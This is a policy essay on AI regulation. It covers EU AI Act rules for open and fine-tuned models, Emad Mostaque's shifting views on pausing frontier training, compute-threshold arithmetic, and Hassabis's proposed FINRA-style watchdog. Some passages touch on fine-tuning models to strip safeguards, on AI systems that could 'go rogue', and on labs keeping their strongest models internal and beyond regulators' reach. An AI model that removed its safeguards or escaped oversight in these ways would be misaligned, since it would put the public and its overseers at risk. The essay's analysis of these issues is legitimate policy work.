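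The rules place little burden on fine-tuners. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, 50,000 times what the fine-tuning in that example needed. Even someone who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. Hobbyists are therefore about as free as Stability AI wanted, and people who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards have the same freedom.

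The rules on making money from a model are more generous than Recital 12b was. A developer may sell optional support or a premium version and keep the exemption, as long as the model itself stays free to use. The developer loses the exemption by charging commercial users while letting academics use the model for free, by requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users, or by offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Stability AI's custom work for clients would probably be allowed under these rules.

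The licence Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL is harder to judge because it prohibited a range of unlawful or misleading uses. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, but some misleading uses don't pose a risk that serious.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

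The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The open letter that Uuk summarised urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

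The bank has until 2 December 2027 to prepare. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for uses such as lending, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

If the Commission orders an open model off the market, it can fine the company that published it and make the model harder to get from repositories, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

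## Frontier systems: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 debate

In March 2023 Mostaque signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most capable AI systems. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so anyone who fears these systems has to act before release, and preferably before training.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and could continue work on existing systems.

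The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and systems to "track model leaks". The last demand was odd for Mostaque to endorse, since a leak gives the weights to the same people as a deliberate release. But he did not help draft the letter. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote it with a few experts and heads of campaign groups, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

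Mostaque explained why he had signed the pause letter in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. He said that the people building these systems had themselves called them a possible threat to humanity and had "no plan to totally mitigate these risks", and that it was time to put commercial priorities aside. His later accounts give more weight to public debate. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had signed because the subject needed more discussion. At the time he expected a very advanced AI to behave like the one in the film *Her*, which outgrows people and leaves them.

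Stability AI had little to lose by putting commercial priorities aside. The company was known for image models and was nowhere near training a rival to GPT-4, so a pause would have held back OpenAI and Google while Stability AI carried on. However, Mostaque later said he had spent much of 2023 wondering whether to compete with such companies, so he may have been giving up an ambition. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quoted two people who doubted the letter for other reasons. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought a pause unworkable unless governments enforced it, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

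Mostaque later misremembered being the only AI chief executive to sign the pause letter. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI lab Conjecture, also signed, as Kahn reported at the time. Mostaque has sometimes made an exception for Elon Musk, who did not announce his own AI company, xAI, until July 2023. Mostaque arguably stood out among the heads of well-known model developers, since those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

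All three did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that May, Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, so Mostaque's signature shows that he took the danger seriously but not what he wanted governments to do about it.

### "Too late"

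By 25 December 2024, when The Cognitive Revolution published its interview with him, Mostaque had given up on a pause. He argued that the world's biggest companies had become AI companies, that governments were building up their own computing power, that the incoming Trump administration would go at full speed, and that no country could risk falling behind. He answered "Absolutely not" to his own question about global coordination.

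Mostaque applied the same reasoning to milder measures. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked about making developers liable for harm, which the pause letter had called for, Mostaque said such rules would not work because they would make a country less competitive. Labenz also suggested a limit on how much computing a person or organisation could use to run AI, and Mostaque compared this to limiting how many people a firm may hire.

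Nearly every safety rule burdens somebody, so this argument would count against almost all of them, yet countries still regulate medicines and aircraft. It is strongest where the winner gains a lasting advantage and nobody can check whether the others are complying. Those conditions may hold for frontier training, but they apply much less to liability, which a country can impose on anyone who sells there, wherever they are based.

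Mostaque still supported some rules. He wanted any AI involved in decisions in a regulated industry to have transparent training data. He also wanted heavy regulation of AI speech, because a copy of a loved one's voice could manipulate people, especially children. He said Stability AI, which was known for releasing its models openly, had built an advanced speech model but withheld it because its capabilities made it dangerous.

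Mostaque was also willing to treat the most capable models differently. He agreed when Labenz summed up his position as controlled access to the strongest systems and open models for everyday use. He said regulation could "come in" for the highly intelligent, specialised models, though he expected this to be very difficult. Controlled access goes further than the guidelines for powerful models in his Senate letter, because it rules out publishing those models' weights.

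For everyday models, Mostaque relied on leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Labenz objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge. Mostaque conceded that a model able to reason over millions of words at once could figure out "just about anything" if a user supplied the material, but he doubted that many people would give it information about weapons. He was right that few people would, but the risk comes from those few.

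Mostaque had become more pessimistic by about spring 2026, when he spoke to Liron Shapira in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. The figure in the title is his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Shapira asked about a treaty that would give governments the means to halt AI development together, and Mostaque said it would be valuable but was probably too late. He argued that building a nuclear weapon takes a whole supply chain, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy. He thought security at the labs was so poor that one should assume Russia, China and North Korea already had the weights of the frontier models.

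If Mostaque is right about the labs' security, keeping a model closed protects less than its developer claims. But publishing the weights could still do further harm, because a spy agency that steals a model has reasons not to share it with criminals.

Mostaque's alternative was a "countervailing force", a network of openly built AI systems that serve individuals and advise governments. Shapira compared this to Musk's plan to counter dangerous AI by building another AI, and asked why Mostaque's would not go rogue as well. Mostaque admitted it could, but thought transparency made that less likely. Even if everyone adopted his plan, he did not expect the risk to fall much below 30 or 40 percent.

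### The choice between a pause and full release

The fullest recent account of Mostaque's views is a debate with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything. The physicist Brian Keating hosted the debate, *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, on his podcast *Into the Impossible*. Mostaque discusses Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in mid-July 2026, so the debate took place then or later.

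Keating asked Mostaque to choose, hypothetically, between permanently pausing all frontier training worldwide and releasing the weights of every frontier model to the public. "I'd definitely pause all Frontier training forever," Mostaque said. He called continued training the most dangerous option and added that open models would catch up with the frontier anyway after a pause.

His preference for the pause therefore conflicts less with openness than it seems to, because he would stop the leaders and let everyone else catch up, which would also spread power more evenly. But he said in the same answer that today's models are already "competent and dangerous". If so, his pause would prevent more dangerous models but let the existing danger spread to anyone with enough computing power.

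The choice was also hypothetical and assumed that the button would work. Mostaque said of the real world, "I don't know how you can pause it." His answer to the hypothetical is good evidence of what he would like to happen, but not of support for any particular law.

Yampolskiy had attacked open release, saying he could not see how someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent could want to give "every psychopath" the most advanced AI. He said an open-source printer driver improves when many people inspect it, but sharing an independent agent that nobody understands or controls makes everyone less safe. This was a reply to the comparison with Linux that Stability AI had made to the Senate, and Mostaque largely accepted Yampolskiy's argument. "I think I would agree with that, actually," he said, before adding that such models were coming anyway.

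They also discussed whether governments could act together. Yampolskiy said humanity would die without global regulation. Keating thought such regulation was impossible. Mostaque had ruled out global coordination in 2024, but now pointed to the international rules on biological and nuclear weapons. He thought very large training runs in particular could be regulated, such as one that trains a model with 100 trillion parameters on a million chips. Such models might be too expensive to serve to customers, as he said GPT-4.5 had been, so the market was already discouraging them. He suggested that campaigners also talk to investors such as SoftBank, who could refuse to pay for giant runs.

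Overall, Mostaque doubted that regulation could keep up, especially once many AI agents work together in what he called swarms. "Doesn't mean we shouldn't try," he said, but he put more faith in good standards and strong defences. When Keating asked what Yampolskiy should work on next, Mostaque suggested finding specific regulations that would stop the danger and could pass.

Mostaque and Yampolskiy agreed most readily about narrow tools, though they may have meant different things by the term. Yampolskiy asked whether the Intelligent Internet was building general superintelligence or narrow tools. When Mostaque said narrow tools, Yampolskiy replied, "God bless you." Yampolskiy's example was a system trained only on protein data, which can fold proteins but cannot play chess or discuss philosophy. Mostaque was describing AI civil servants, doctors and lawyers, and he had told Shapira that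 his company was building a general-purpose agent. An AI lawyer has to understand language, people and much of ordinary life, so someone might be able to fine-tune it to do much more than legal work.

### The 10^27 threshold

Mostaque supported his claim that a pause was no longer possible by telling Keating that today's frontier models are below the "1E27 pause level that we talked about years ago", meaning 10^27 operations of training compute. The pause letter contains no such level, and the institute's FAQ says only that a pause could, for example, apply to training runs above some threshold, without naming one. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the model the signatories wanted nobody to surpass, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a limit of 10^27 would have allowed models trained with 50 times as much compute. Mostaque may have been thinking of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's reporting rule,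 or of a private discussion.

Whether the frontier models of 2026 really are below 10^27 is a separate matter. For Kimi K3 he is almost certainly right. In *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* (2026), a Moonshots episode of 19 July on which Mostaque was a guest, the panel said that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion for each token. If Moonshot AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the upper end of what the panel said earlier large models had used, the main training run took about

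6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

That is less than a hundredth of the 10^27 Mostaque mentioned, and slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the number of tokens would still leave it under a fiftieth of Mostaque's figure. The calculation excludes any later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, but that stage would have to use far more compute than the main run for the total to reach 10^27.

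For the strongest American models the claim is harder to check, because their developers do not publish the figures. Mostaque told Keating that today's frontier models can be trained on thousands of chips. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 5,000 of them would need almost 16 years to reach 10^27 operations. But 100,000 would need about nine and a half months, and a million would need 29 days. In December 2024 Mostaque described Musk's cluster of 100,000 chips and said he was about to train on a million. A leading lab could therefore have passed 10^27 by the summer of 2026.

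His broader point holds despite the mistake about the letter. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. He told Shapira that a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters had matched the previous summer's frontier models. Training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU's threshold. A fixed compute limit can delay a dangerous ability, but officials would have to keep lowering the limit to stop that ability from spreading. Each reduction would cover more small developers.

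### Will open models spread regardless?

Mostaque's reply to Yampolskiy, that such models are coming anyway, has become his main defence of open release. On the Moonshots episode he predicted that open models capable of serious cyberattacks would appear within "a quarter or two", which means by about January 2027. He said Chinese models were weaker at such attacks because their developers had trained them on little data about software vulnerabilities, but that anyone who had the data could add it, so the only thing left to do was build defences.

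Open models can help with that. Mostaque told Keating that Hugging Face had used GLM, an open Chinese model, to defend itself against an OpenAI model, because frontier developers restrict the use of their models for cybersecurity. A closed model may well refuse to help a defender study an attack. But the attacker can download the same open model, and defence takes longer in some fields than in others. A company can patch its software within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

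The spread is probably not inevitable either. Hobbyists can fine-tune a model like Kimi K3, but only a few organisations can train one, and they choose whether to publish it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, noted that China's president, Xi Jinping, had signalled continued support for open models that July. Mostaque described Xi's position similarly to the Moonshots audience, and added that Chinese labs had told him official approval of a new model now took about a week instead of 60 days. Because Beijing can also refuse approval, the supply of strong open models depends partly on a policy it could change.

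The host, Peter Diamandis, asked whether Washington would restrict the use of Chinese open models in the United States. The investor Dave Blundin, not Mostaque, answered. Moonshot AI had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights around 27 July. Blundin thought the White House ought to be discussing whether to negotiate with China before the weights were published, but he doubted that officials would move fast enough.

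Mostaque instead explained why people would want such models. He recalled that in 2022 Stable Diffusion's rivals were slightly better but full of restrictions, and that users built an ecosystem around the open model. He expected the same to happen again, since Fable 5 switched him to a weaker model even when he wanted to talk about philosophy. A ban on Chinese models would have to overcome that demand, and it would not stop people elsewhere from using them.

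### Hassabis's watchdog and unreleased models

On 14 July, a few days before that episode, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Frontier labs would share their models with the body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported.

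The idea moved quickly. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, noted that within three days Bloomberg was reporting that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power from the first day to block a model's release.

Mostaque asked how such a body would reach a lab that never releases its model. FINRA has power over brokers because they generally need to be members to do business with the public, but a lab that uses its best model only internally, perhaps to design the next one or to make discoveries, would never start the 30-day clock. Amodei's agency would have the same problem if its main power were to block releases. Mostaque had already discussed with Keating, in the earlier Into the Impossible interview *Emad Mostaque*, why such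 labs hold back their most powerful models.

It was Daniel Jeffries, a former Stability AI executive, not Mostaque, who objected that a body funded by the industry would end up serving it. The two objections call for different remedies. Independent funding and outside members might reduce the risk of capture, but they would not bring unreleased models within the body's reach. A rule that applied during training would cover those models, whether it required a report on a large training run, as Biden's order had, or a halt, as the pause letter had demanded.

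Hassabis's plan also leaves a gap for open models. The strongest now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which can publish their weights without joining an American organisation.
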